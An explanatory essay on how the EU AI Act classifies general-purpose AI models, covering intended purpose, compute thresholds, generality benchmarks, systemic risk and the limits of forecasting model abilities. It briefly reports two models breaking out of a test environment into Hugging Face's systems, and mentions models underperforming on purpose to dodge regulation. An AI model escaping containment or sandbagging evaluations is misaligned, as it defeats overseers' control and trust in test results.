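# Whether to designate general-purpose AI models as high-risk, and by what indicators

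## General-purpose models and the law of product safety

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform many distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. The usual examples are the large language models behind today's chatbots, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral. The same model may draft letters, write software, summarise medical notes and sort job applications, even if its maker had none of these uses in mind. General-purpose models fit awkwardly into product safety law because it developed around products sold for a stated use, such as lifts, toys and pacemakers.

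The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is the main attempt to fit general-purpose models into product safety law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021 as a law about uses of AI, with a ban on some, strict duties for "high-risk" ones and lighter duties for others. The member states' governments and the European Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Some American states have passed laws on "frontier models", general models whose training took more than a set amount of computation. All of these lawmakers have had to decide whether to attach special duties to the model itself or only to the products that companies build with it. If they attach duties to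 the model, they also need a measurement to identify which models those duties should cover.

### From the training run to the hiring tool

Suppose an imaginary company, Alder, trains a large language model. In a large first run, it passes trillions of words of text through a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the network predicts text well. Further training makes the model follow instructions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission means to enforce the Act's chapter on models. The Commission interprets a model's lifecycle as legally beginning at the start of the large first run and including everything Alder does to the model afterwards.

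Alder can release the model in two main ways. It can offer an interface over the internet (an API), through which customers send text to Alder's computers and get an answer back while the weights stay with Alder. Or it can publish the weights for download, so that anyone can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Either way, Alder has placed the model on the market and is its *provider*, even if Alder is based outside the EU or the download sits on another company's website. A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, for money or free of charge. As the provider, Alder must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If it releases the weights under a genuinely free licence, most of the documentation duties no longer apply, unless the model belongs to the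 Act's top tier.

A second company, Birch, pays for access to the model, writes instructions for it, adds a user interface and a link to a database of applicants, and sells the result to employers as a tool that ranks candidates. Birch has made an *AI system*, a usable product that contains one or more models. The distinction matters in practice because nobody can give an instruction to a language model without an interface, which *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) calls an "inert matrix". Birch is a *downstream developer* from Alder's point of view and the provider of the system in law. A supermarket chain then buys the tool and uses it to sift applications, which makes the chain the *deployer*, the party that uses an AI system in its own work.

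Companies often hold several of these roles at once. If Alder also runs a chatbot on its own model, it is the provider of both the model and the system. If Birch retrains the model on its own data, it may become the provider of a new model. The European Commission would normally treat Birch as such a provider only if the retraining used more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and it acknowledges that few modifications are currently that large. A company that lightly tunes Alder's model for hiring is therefore responsible for its hiring tool, while Alder remains responsible for the model.

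### What is it for?

The maker of a conventional product states what it is for, and much of safety law depends on that statement. The stated purpose determines which hazards the maker must examine, which tests are relevant, what the instructions must warn about and what counts as misuse. For example, a ladder maker tests the ladder with people standing on the rungs, but does not have to certify it for use as a bridge.

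The AI Act takes over this idea as the *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider intends, as set out in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Any other use is misuse, even if the provider could reasonably have foreseen it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways for a system to become high-risk. The first is that its intended purpose makes it a safety part of a regulated product, or a regulated product itself, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. The second is that its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment, education and law enforcement.

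Birch's tool is on the list. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) collects the draft's recruitment examples, and they show how finely purpose can cut. A tool that scores and filters candidates is high-risk if its scores are the main input to the decision. A tool that looks for discriminatory wording in a job advert is not. A tool that writes up a job description from qualifications a person has chosen may escape, while one that comes up with the required qualifications itself is high-risk. Alder's model could sit inside all four. (The duties for such listed uses start on 2 December 2027, after an amendment in 2026 postponed them.)

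Any honest description of what Alder's model is for would be too broad to be useful. Alder cannot test for fairness in hiring, accuracy in medical notes and safety in a power station all at once, and it doesn't know which of these uses its customers have in mind. If it named one narrow purpose instead, it would be misdescribing what it sells.

The Commission has tried to broaden the concept of intended purpose, at least for finished systems such as chatbots. Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its uses, the intended purpose will include high-risk uses, and the whole system is high-risk. A disclaimer in the terms of service won't help a provider whose advertising promotes the disclaimed use. Model companies have objected that this would cover nearly everything, since a general model can be used for any task. A member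 of the Commission's AI Act Advisory Forum who writes as abeldantas replies in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* that the rule depends on how a provider presents and limits its system, and that a system is not high-risk merely because it is capable of a high-risk use. Providers can exclude other uses, abeldantas argues, because they already train their models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions.

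The reply is correct about the draft's wording but less convincing about how easily a provider could block uses such as hiring. A request to rank five job applicants looks much like a request to compare five documents, and a model that refused both would be a poor product. The rule also shifts responsibility to buyers, who may not expect it. If Alder really does exclude hiring from its chatbot's uses and the supermarket ranks applicants with it anyway, the supermarket has changed the system's purpose and can take on a provider's duties. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of 2026.

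None of this applies to a company that sells only access to a model, not a finished system. To cover that company, the law has to classify models by something other than purpose.

### Weighing vans

Legislators face a similar problem with road vehicles. They can't know whether a van will carry flowers or gravel, or whether its driver will be careful or reckless, so they have long regulated vehicles by weight. In most of Europe, an ordinary car licence covers vehicles with a permitted mass of up to 3.5 tonnes, and anything heavier generally needs a lorry licence.

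Weight here is an *indicator*, a measurable quantity that decides whether special rules apply. The 3.5 tonnes are the *threshold*, the value at which the legal consequence begins. Classifying the vehicle as heavy, which brings extra duties, corresponds to what AI law calls *designation*. Weight is only a proxy for danger, but heavy vehicles take longer to stop and hit harder, and a weighbridge can measure weight without dispute. The threshold does produce some odd cases, such as an electric van that exceeds it only because of its battery.

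A driver stopped in a four-tonne van cannot avoid the rule by proving that the brakes are excellent. Under a *rebuttable presumption*, the van's weight would still trigger the rule automatically, but the driver could present evidence that it should not apply and would bear the burden of proof.

The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in its top tier, models "with systemic risk", if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that a computer performs. The American state laws usually start at 10^26. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model by its own decision, whether or not the model meets a threshold.

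### When is a model general-purpose?

All of this depends on being able to tell a general-purpose model from any other kind. The Act's definition covers a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can go into a variety of downstream products. It excludes models that are still in research or development and not yet on the market. The definition contains no numerical criterion or list of tasks. The European Commission decided that a precise list was not feasible and that the many companies that need to check their own status should have a simple test.

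Its working test, from July 2025, has two parts. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and if it can generate language, as text or speech, or else turn text into images or video. Language gets its special place because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission thinks no other kind of output opens up so many abilities. Computation is there because it rolls the size of the model and the amount of training data into one figure. For an ordinary language model the estimate is a single multiplication:

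C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data.

A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and a lot of training data should count as general. The Commission based its threshold on the compute typically used to train such models. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that the consultation draft proposed 10^22. The Commission then raised the figure to 10^23, because the models trained with less compute were research models from universities and non-profits, which it did not think representative. The Stack, a technology news site, reported in July 2025 that the research group Epoch AI had still identified at least 201 models above the higher threshold and another 126 that might be.

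The compute figure and the recital can give different results. In the Commission's worked examples, a language model with 600 million parameters exceeds the compute threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. A model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below it, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion. The Commission calls its test "indicative" and allows exceptions in both directions. The guidelines do not bind providers, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over the definition.

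Three cases show how the test behaves:

- **A chess engine** trained with 10^24 FLOP is ten times over the compute line, but it produces moves and no language. It fails the test, and since it can only play chess, the definition gives the same answer.
- **A speech transcriber** trained with 10^24 FLOP does produce text, so it passes. Yet transcribing is all it can do. The Commission treats it as an exception and leaves it out.
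- **A small chatbot** is harder. The Commission's example is a text model trained with 10^22 FLOP that cannot perform a wide range of tasks, and it is out of scope. But the example assumes the very thing that a regulator would want to find out. Suppose that the 3.8-billion-parameter model translates, answers questions and writes passable code. The number puts it outside and the definition arguably puts it inside, and the guidelines offer no method for deciding what "competently" or "wide range" means.

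### Measuring generality directly

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, ran a pool of outside experts on such questions between September 2024 and June 2025. Burden and colleagues wrote the pool's proposal for testing how general a model is. They begin with 14 cognitive abilities from earlier research and keep the four they consider most relevant: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. Before any testing, they exclude models that cannot take instructions for varied tasks, which rules out the chess engine and presumably the transcriber.

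The evaluators test the remaining models on ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), a set of more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model, following written rubrics, has rated how much of each ability every question demands. A question might demand a lot of logic and hardly any searching. To score a model on logic, the evaluators group the questions by their demand for logic and discard those that demand more of another ability. The model's score is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Burden and colleagues would like to tie the scale to people, so that level 3 means a question that one person in a thousand can answer.

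The scores for each ability then need combining. An evaluator can average them and set a bar for the average, or can require a pass in, say, three abilities out of four. The method of averaging makes little difference for most of the models they tried. The height of the bar makes a great deal, as a selection from their results shows:

| Model | Average score | Bar at 3.0 | Bar at 4.0 | Bar at 4.5 |
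|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1.61 | out | out | out |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | out | out | out |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.73 | in | out | out |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | in | out | out |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | in | in | out |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | in | in | in |

The 14-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek trained on the output of a much larger one, scores higher than a Llama model with 29 times as many parameters. A rule based on size alone would rank the two in the wrong order. But the score threshold has problems too. Burden and colleagues suggest that 4.0 matches intuition and say it captures GPT-4o, but their own table puts GPT-4o just below it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which millions of people used for many kinds of tasks through ChatGPT, would not count as general-purpose even at a threshold of 3.0. The smallest Llama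 model, which has the billion parameters that the recital mentions, falls far short.

The exam also takes much more work than one multiplication. Researchers would need something like 100,000 people to confirm that only one person in 100,000 can answer a question, so the top of the human scale has to be extrapolated. A search engine or a calculator can raise a model's score, so the regulator would have to decide in advance which tools to allow. A provider that wants to avoid the duties has a reason to make its model do badly on purpose, so the tests need controlled conditions.

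Burden and colleagues leave it to the authorities to choose the threshold. The Commission has kept its compute test for now, but has noted that it may consider benchmarks in the future.

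## Three things a high-risk label can attach to

The AI Act has categories for high-risk systems and models with systemic risk, but not for "high-risk models". In everyday talk, people confuse the two categories. Someone who calls Alder's language model high-risk may mean that a company sells it for a sensitive purpose, such as ranking job applicants. They may mean that somebody could use it for such a purpose, whatever Alder intended. Or they may mean that the model is dangerous in itself because it is so capable or so widely used.

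EU lawmakers have drafted rules based on each of the three. They classify products by intended use. For general-purpose AI, they first wrote a rule based on possible use, then replaced it with one based on the model's capabilities and impact.

| The label attaches to | Legal text | Trigger | Who carries most of the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intended use | AI Act, Article 6 and Annex III | The provider offers the system for a listed purpose | Birch, which sells the hiring tool |
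| Any possible use | Council text of December 2022 | Someone could use the system for a listed purpose, and the provider has not validly excluded this | Alder |
| The model's capabilities or impact | AI Act, Articles 3(65), 51 and 55 | The model matches the most advanced models, or has an equivalent impact | Alder |

### The intended use

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal dealt only with uses of AI. Its list of sensitive uses, which became Annex III, has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list suited the Commission's aim of leaving most AI alone. In its answers to common questions about the Act, the Commission says it estimated at the time that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

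The duties that come with the label also depend on knowing how a system will be used. Birch must manage the risks of its hiring tool, train and test it on suitable data, keep logs, register it in an EU database and make sure that a person can oversee it. Knowing that the tool ranks applicants makes each duty concrete. Oversight, for instance, means that a recruiter can see why the tool ranked someone last and can overrule it.

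Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. The provider must document its reasoning before it sells the system. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, so Birch's ranking tool cannot use it. Lawmakers have also narrowed the other route to the label, which covers safety parts of regulated products. Under the amending regulation of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient counts as a safety part only if its failure would endanger health and safety.

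The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of the EU (where the member states' governments negotiate laws), drafted an article confirming that selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring anyone under the Act, and that whoever gave the system a listed purpose would count as its provider. Alder would have had no obligations under the Act, while Birch would have had to vouch for the training data of a model it had not trained and could not inspect.

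### Any use it might have

France took over the chair in 2022 and took the opposite approach. Its draft gave general-purpose systems a definition and duties of their own. Officials from the member states discussed the draft on 17 May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The Czech presidency completed the text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which is dated 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ministers adopted it as their negotiating position on 6 December. The governments had therefore decided to regulate general-purpose AI before the release of ChatGPT, which is usually credited with prompting that decision.

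Their definition was much wider than today's. It covered any system that its provider meant to perform "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition and translation, so it would have included the speech transcriber that the Commission now leaves out.

The draft's main device was to apply the requirements for high-risk systems to any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. Wherever those requirements mentioned the intended purpose, the provider had to substitute "possible use" as a high-risk system. Article 9 required providers to identify the risks most likely to arise in view of the intended purpose, so Alder would have had to identify the risks most likely to arise in hiring, exam marking, border control and the running of a power grid. Article 10 required training data that suited the geographical and functional setting of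 the intended use, so Alder's data would have had to suit every setting on the list at once.

The Council recognised this difficulty and suspended the requirements until the Commission had adapted them to general-purpose systems in a separate legal act, due within 18 months of the AI Act's entry into force. Providers would then have checked their own compliance, without an outside assessor.

It also exempted providers from these duties if they explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions. But the exclusion had to be in good faith, and it failed if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A company that sells thousands of customers a model able to rank job applicants always has such reasons. A strict reading would have exempted hardly any provider of a capable model, while a loose one would have exempted any provider that added a paragraph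 to its terms of service.

BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, objected that the rule "defies the logic of the risk-based approach" and would cut Europe off from general-purpose AI in high-risk areas. The second objection is understandable, because Alder's cheapest option would have been to forbid every listed use, which would have left Birch with no model to build on. The first is less convincing, since a risk exists whether or not the seller mentions it in the manual. The problem with the Council's rule was that it required an assessment nobody could complete.

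The idea has since come back in a narrower form. From 2 December 2026, the July 2026 amendments ban AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. For providers, the ban covers systems made for that purpose, as well as any system that lacks adequate safeguards and whose design or capabilities make such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A rule about possible use is workable here because providers can test for a specific output, for example by trying to make an image generator undress a person in a photograph.

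### The model itself

Parliament was still working on its position when ChatGPT came out. In February 2023 its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, suggested that the high-risk list include systems that generate complex text without human oversight. The centre-right member Axel Voss objected that this would make many harmless activities high-risk. His objection was sound, because the list was made up of uses and the suggestion would have added a kind of output that includes both wedding speeches and fake news reports.

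Parliament left text generators off the list in the position it adopted on 14 June 2023. Instead, it wrote duties for providers of "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Providers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts in testing, document the model and register it. These duties attached to the model regardless of its use. They had no threshold, so they would have been much the same for a university's small model as for GPT-4.

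The December 2023 compromise between Parliament and the Council split those duties in two. The documentation and copyright duties described earlier applied to every provider of a general-purpose model, and duties about risk applied only to a top tier. Governments were divided over whether to bind models at all, and France, Germany and Italy had argued in November for codes of conduct. A small top tier let Parliament keep the principle of binding models while sparing most developers the expensive duties about risk.

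The name for the tier, "systemic risk", has a definition in Article 3(65) with three parts:

- The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
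- It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of companies from Alder through Birch to the supermarket.

Suppose that Alder's model can guide an untrained person through an attack on a hospital's network. This looks like a systemic risk because weaker models can't do it, the harm is foreseeable, and the ability carries over to every product built on the model. Now suppose that Birch's hiring tool marks down applicants with foreign names. This harms fundamental rights and may happen at scale, but far simpler software can do the same, so it is doubtful that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The Act addresses this risk mainly by regulating the hiring tool.

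A provider in the top tier has four extra duties under Article 55. It must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders. Alder can meet these duties without stating what the model is for.

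### When a buyer changes the use

Someone can still use a general product for a sensitive purpose that its maker ruled out, and Article 25 determines who is then responsible. The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives the wording as amended in July 2026.

If the supermarket uses Alder's chatbot to rank applicants even though Alder has excluded hiring, the supermarket takes on all the provider's duties that Birch has. Alder stops being the provider of that particular system but remains responsible for the model. Normally, Alder would also have to help the supermarket by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. But a company that has "clearly specified" that its system is not to become a high-risk one owes none of this.

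The Council's 2022 text would have voided such an exclusion if the provider had reason to expect misuse, but Article 25 has no such good-faith test. Article 25 also fits poorly with the Commission's draft guidelines, under which a chatbot on general sale is already high-risk unless its provider consistently limits its uses. If the Commission adopts the guidelines unchanged, most of the ordinary chatbots that buyers turn into high-risk systems will be ones whose providers had excluded high-risk uses, and those providers need not help the buyers.

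Birch is better placed because it builds a system on Alder's model. Anyone who supplies a component of a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access the provider will get. The 2026 amendment extended this requirement to suppliers of AI models and made breaches punishable by fines. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

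All this depends on knowing when a purpose has changed. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, warns that the intended purpose and risk class are harder to identify for general-purpose systems and for agents, which carry out tasks on their own. An employee who pastes five CVs into an office assistant may make the employer a provider without anyone having decided to change the assistant's purpose.

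### Why the hiring tool can wait

Alder's model duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes the powers that began that day. The AI Office can demand documents, get access to a model and evaluate it, order corrective measures, impose fines and have a model taken off the market. A model already on sale before August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply.

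The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on the same day. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before that date, and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 25 is in the same chapter of the Act, so its transfer of duties to the supermarket is delayed too.

Lawmakers delayed the rules for hiring tools because the necessary standards and authorities were not ready, not because they had concluded that hiring tools are less dangerous than models. A provider of a high-risk system needs technical standards that turn phrases such as "appropriate human oversight" into something it can build and check. It also needs a national authority to answer to and, for some products, an approved body to assess them. 高 reports, from a briefing by the European Parliament's think tank, that by March 2026 only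 eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was. The deadline had passed the previous August. The duties for models require much less preparation. One office in Brussels supervises them, and a voluntary code of practice, which experts finished in July 2025, explains how to comply.

The Commission had wanted to start the high-risk rules once the standards were available, with a final limit of 16 months' delay for listed uses. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates and used the whole 16 months. The wait may be longer for some products. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the rules begin stays outside them until its design changes significantly, and a single unit sold in time protects later units of the same type and model. Birch could launch its tool in November 2027 and go on selling it unchanged to private employers. (Systems meant for public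 authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

### Danger or uncertainty

For now, the label on the model, "systemic risk", is the one with legal force. Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, doubts that it refers to anything definite. In *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025), he argues that the term stands in for ignorance about what these models will do. In finance, it refers to a known mechanism, in which one institution fails and pulls down others that depend on it. The AI Act stretches the term to cover harm to democracy, equality and public infrastructure, where the mechanisms are mostly conjecture. Carey thinks the legal tests do not fill this gap, because they compare new models with old ones and so leave the companies and the drafters of a voluntary code to work out what the danger is.

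The European Commission's *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the ones recorded in the most advanced models. A model therefore belongs in the top tier if it is among the most capable, which the law presumes if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Nobody has to identify a harm at any step, so the most advanced models would qualify even if every leading model were harmless. The link to harm comes from the recital's opening premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities".

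To add a use to the high-risk list, the Commission must consider how severe and likely the harm is, whether people can opt out, whether they are in a weak position and whether the damage can be undone. By contrast, the criteria for designating a model are mostly features of the model and its market, such as its training data, autonomy and number of users.

Carey conflates a company's uncertainty about whether the duties apply to it with its uncertainty about what it should guard against. On the first point, the compute threshold is fairly clear, and a company can estimate before training where its model will fall. Carey also says that no one can determine whether a model has high-impact capabilities until it has been released or developers have worked with it. Recital 111 makes the weaker claim that the full range of capabilities "could be better understood" then.

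On the second point, the Act is vague, but Recital 110 does give examples of systemic risks, including help with biological and chemical weapons, offensive hacking, loss of human control and large-scale disinformation. At least one of these has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A list of intended uses would not have covered this, because nobody had sold the models for it. According to 高, Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post.

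Carey gives the example of a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP that could still be dangerous inside critical infrastructure. That danger comes from how the model is used, and the Act has a separate label for dangerous uses, with critical infrastructure on the list in Annex III. The example counts against the threshold only if the threshold is supposed to catch every dangerous application.

His point about delegation is stronger. Article 55 requires Alder to assess systemic risks but leaves their selection largely to the code of practice. The final code requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Article 3(65) explicitly names risks to fundamental rights, but under the code companies only have to consider them when looking for further risks. Carey had criticised the third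 draft for demoting these risks in the same way, and expected companies to favour dangers they can measure. Model providers took part in the consultations on the code, alongside academics and civil society groups.

He also finds a gap between models and systems. A companionship app built on Alder's model does not serve a listed purpose, so its developer owes users little more than notice that they are talking to a machine, however much influence the app gains over them. Alder's duties extend to risks from the model's use, which narrows the gap in principle, but Alder may know very little about the app. Carey considers giving the app's developer further duties, but notes that small companies would struggle to meet them and that responsibility for the risk would be split among many parties.

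## How far the uses of a general model can be predicted

Article 55 requires Alder to assess the risks from its model's development, release and use. Alder has to start before any customer uses the model, so a large part of the assessment is a forecast. Alder must predict what the model will be able to do, what people will do with it and what other companies will add to it. Predicting one of these well doesn't mean Alder can predict the others. Alder might know to two decimal places how well its next model will predict text without foreseeing that a supermarket will use it to rank job applicants.

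### Smooth averages and sudden skills

Developers can predict a model's *loss* quite well. During training, a language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. The less probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the higher the loss, which developers average over a large body of text. Researchers showed in 2020 that this average falls along a regular curve as models and their training data grow. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the usual form of the curve:

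L = E + A / P^a + B / D^b

L is the loss, P is again the number of parameters, and D is again the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model became. Developers estimate E and the other constants by training a series of small models. If a is 0.3, for instance, multiplying the number of parameters by ten halves the second term.

But customers want a model for particular skills, and as models grow, these can improve quite differently from the average. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2022) gives three-digit addition in OpenAI's GPT-3 as one example. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the version with 175 billion got 80%. Google DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a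 multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the full model, with 280 billion, reached 60%.

The two patterns are compatible because any one skill makes up a tiny part of the average. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If a model suddenly learns to add and its loss on those tokens drops from 2 to 0, its average loss falls by only 0.0002, too little to notice on the curve. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than any one day.

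In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one case, a developer misread why its own model had failed. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's architecture was the cause and suggested training a model with a different one. Google later trained PaLM, a much larger model with the same general architecture as GPT-3, and it beat chance.

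### Ten steps in a row

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. A long sum usually counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting all n steps right is p^n. For a task of ten steps, this gives:

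| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When tasks take many steps, someone who records only completed tasks will see little change as the model's accuracy per step rises from 50% to 80%, but a large increase as it rises from 90% to 99%, even though the first improvement is far larger in percentage points.

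Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on models of the GPT-3 family. They kept the models' answers to arithmetic problems and changed only the scoring, so that an answer with one wrong digit scored higher than an answer with four. The jumps turned into smooth curves. They also wrote more test questions, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will probably score zero on a test of a hundred questions. On the longer test, even the small models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two all-or-nothing scores.

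Schaeffer and colleagues' result is less reassuring for a regulator than for a statistician, because the all-or-nothing score is often the one that tracks the harm. An attempt to break into a hospital's network, for example, fails if only nine of its ten steps work. Their result does offer an earlier warning if evaluators can split a dangerous task into steps and measure each one, since they may then see a model approaching the steep part of the table before it completes the task reliably.

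This method only works for tasks that somebody has thought of and knows how to split into steps. It also works less well when the steps are not independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they are not. A model that misunderstands the goal will get many steps wrong together. If there is even one step it can never do, its chance of success is zero, however good it is at the others.

The way tests are scored doesn't fully explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that a smoother measure showed small models improving on six BIG-Bench tasks while their test scores stayed flat, but they could not use it to predict the scale at which the scores would rise. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports jumps that remained when the scoring changed. On MMLU and a similar exam called C-Eval, the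 researchers measured the probability that models gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually. That probability still began to rise only after the training loss had fallen below a certain value.

### Luck in the training run

More recent research has moved from the shape of the jumps to how many skills follow a usable trend at all. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably with scale on 18 of them (39%). On the others, it got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, fluctuated or showed no trend.

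The trend could also depend on details of the experiment. On a test of common-sense questions, the scores of one research team's models followed a smooth curve, while those of another team's models went up and down. Both teams had trained their models on the same collection of web text, but they had used different model designs and different numbers of answer options. Lourie, Hu and Cho think better methods may eventually solve the problem. For now, a developer who has found a reliable trend for one skill has little reason to expect one for another.

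Some of the irregularity is due to chance. Developers start a training run by setting the parameters to random values, and two runs that differ only in those values can produce models with different skills. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes many small models that researchers trained separately on addition and then tested on longer numbers than those used in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly. A developer who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden breakthrough merely because the smaller model happened to fall into the bad group and the larger one into the good group.

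*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) investigates the mechanism in Pythia, a family of open models, using five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten training runs at each size. A skill appeared abruptly when the model learned the relevant attention pattern, meaning which earlier words to draw on for the task. Commercial models are far larger, and larger models are more likely to learn a given skill, so luck may matter less for the skills that large models already have. It could still matter for skills at the edge of what they can do, and a company that can afford only one full-size training run could not tell whether it had.

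Lourie, Cho and colleagues are more optimistic in their 2026 paper. They trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters and found that even the smallest follow a regular loss curve if developers tune the training settings thoroughly. Trying 16 combinations of settings per model size wasn't enough to estimate the curve reliably, but 256 was. They also rely on earlier research which found that two models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data, even if they differ in size or design.

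This would be more useful to developers that are catching up, because they can look at what an existing model with a similar loss can do, at least if they trained on similar data. The first company to reach a new level of loss has no such model to look at. It can forecast the loss and may be confident that a definite set of abilities comes with it, but it won't know which ones.

Ganguli and colleagues point out that even a finished language model may have skills that go unnoticed until somebody happens to ask for them, because users can type anything into it. They found one such skill when they tried language models as recommendation systems. They were surprised that the larger models could do the job to some extent with hardly any examples of people's preferences. Anthropic makes the related point that safety testing relies on testers knowing in advance what to look for.

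### What people turned out to do

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a "research preview". By July 2025 it had about 700 million weekly users, who sent 18 billion messages a week. *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, remarks that few people would have predicted this.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, gives the most detailed account of what those users were doing. The economists sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and the summer of 2025. Software removed personal details, and a language model then sorted each message by topic and purpose, using the preceding ten messages as context. No researcher read the messages. To check the sorting, the economists compared the language model's decisions with people's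 on a public set of conversations.

| Share of messages | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Not related to paid work | 53% | 73% |
| *By topic:* | | |
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice | 29% | 29% |
| Writing and editing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help, including programming | 12% | 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | 7% |

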